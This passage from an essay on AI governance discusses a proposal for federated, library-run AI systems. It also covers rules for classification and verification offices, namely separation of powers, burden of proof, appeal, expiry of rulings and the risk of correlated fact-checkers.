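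For federation, Stanger borrows an idea from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of Oxford. For example, a county historical society would run a small AI system on its own records. Each answer would cite the box and folder it came from, and a resident could correct a misdated photograph. The system would shut down after three years unless the society's board voted to renew it. Stanger would start with 100 to 150 such institutions, many of them public libraries. She estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and that the full national version would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five.

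She says that none of this is hypothetical, but her examples are mostly public consultations. In 2024 Taiwan's government asked 447 citizens, chosen to represent the population, how platforms should deal with deepfake investment scams, and some of their views went into law. Nearly nine in ten wanted platforms to detect and label AI-made content. This is a good example of citizens helping to write a rule, though the rule they favoured gave platforms more power to classify content. The consultation did not test whether a hundred libraries could run AI systems that people would prefer to ChatGPT. The libraries might also end up renting the same company's model, and a change by that company would then affect all of them.

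### Rules for offices that have to decide

Some decisions need an office with power. For example, a bank must know whether to release a payment, and an election official must say when the polls open. A few rules would reduce the harm a faction could do if it took over such an office.

**Those who classify should be separate from those who punish.** An office that rates claims would have no power to fine an author, and another body would have to look at the evidence before imposing a penalty. Likewise, if a forum bans someone as a suspected bot, her bank should not automatically freeze her account. By contrast, South Africa's law let the Director of Census send an entry in the race register to any department that wanted it.

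**The classifier should bear the burden of proof.** Before labelling Marta's post false, the office would have to show that her ward was open at night and publish its evidence. An issuer that refused her a credential as a duplicate would have to produce the earlier record. But an issuer that deletes its data to protect privacy may have nothing left to show an appeal body. Some liars would also go unlabelled because nobody could prove them wrong.

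Decisions about claims and people should be open to independent appeal. Stanger criticises Meta's Oversight Board because a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. In January 2025 Meta rewrote its rules on speech and ended its American fact-checking programme without consulting the Board. Stanger once thought universities could provide independent oversight, but now doubts it because many depend on AI companies for computing power and research credits. An appeal body needs money and a remit that the office it reviews cannot take away.

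**Powers and rulings can expire.** England's press licensing system ended partly because Parliament had to keep renewing the Act behind it. Individual rulings can have time limits too. Suppose an office labels 10,000 posts as false and is wrong about 500 of them. If 1 in 20 of the wronged authors appeals and wins, 475 mistaken labels remain. If every label lapses after two years unless the office proves its case again, those mistakes can disappear without an appeal, though the office must also prove the 9,500 correct labels again or lose them. When a personhood credential expires, the burden falls on the holder, who has to pass the test again. The safer default is for penalties and official powers to expire while people's access continues.

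Systems that verify people should still let unverified people take part. Andhra Pradesh let people without a working smartcard collect their pensions. A website could similarly let unverified accounts post five times a day but leave them out of its polls. Somebody with 1,000 fake accounts could publish 5,000 messages a day, so the site would need filters, and readers would have to put up with some spam. In return, a person whom every credential issuer had wrongly refused could still say so in public.

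### What several judges cost

All these rules take time to apply. A false message about the date of an election does its damage within hours, while an appeal body may need weeks. One compromise would let an official block such a message for 48 hours, as long as a public copy is kept, and a judge would have to approve any extension. The public copy matters as much as the deadline, because a captured office could still misuse the two days before a vote.

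Independent bodies will also contradict one another. A parent who finds two opposite ratings of a claim about a vaccine may stop trusting either, which is the cynicism that Arendt feared. Publishing the evidence with each rating can help her choose between them, if she has the time and knowledge to use it.

People who want a particular verdict can shop around for it, as banks did with rating agencies before 2008. If ten checkers each wrongly approve 5% of false claims, and their mistakes are unrelated, someone who submits a false claim to all ten has a 40% chance of getting it approved by at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Assigning each claim to one checker at random would bring this back to 5%. Requiring people to publish every verdict they requested would do the same, if readers took the rejections seriously.

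Bodies that look separate can lose their independence, and this is the hardest problem to see. Ten checkers that use the same AI model may repeat the same mistake, and the earlier calculation about a minister who could capture every checker at once applies equally to a company that supplies them all. Shared funding can also connect them. Meta had been paying its American fact-checking partners, so several organisations lost income because of a single decision in 2025. Stanger's federation would face a similar problem if one government paid the $50 billion or more that the full system requires. Each body could publish who pays it and which model it uses, so that outsiders could at least count how many independent judges there are.
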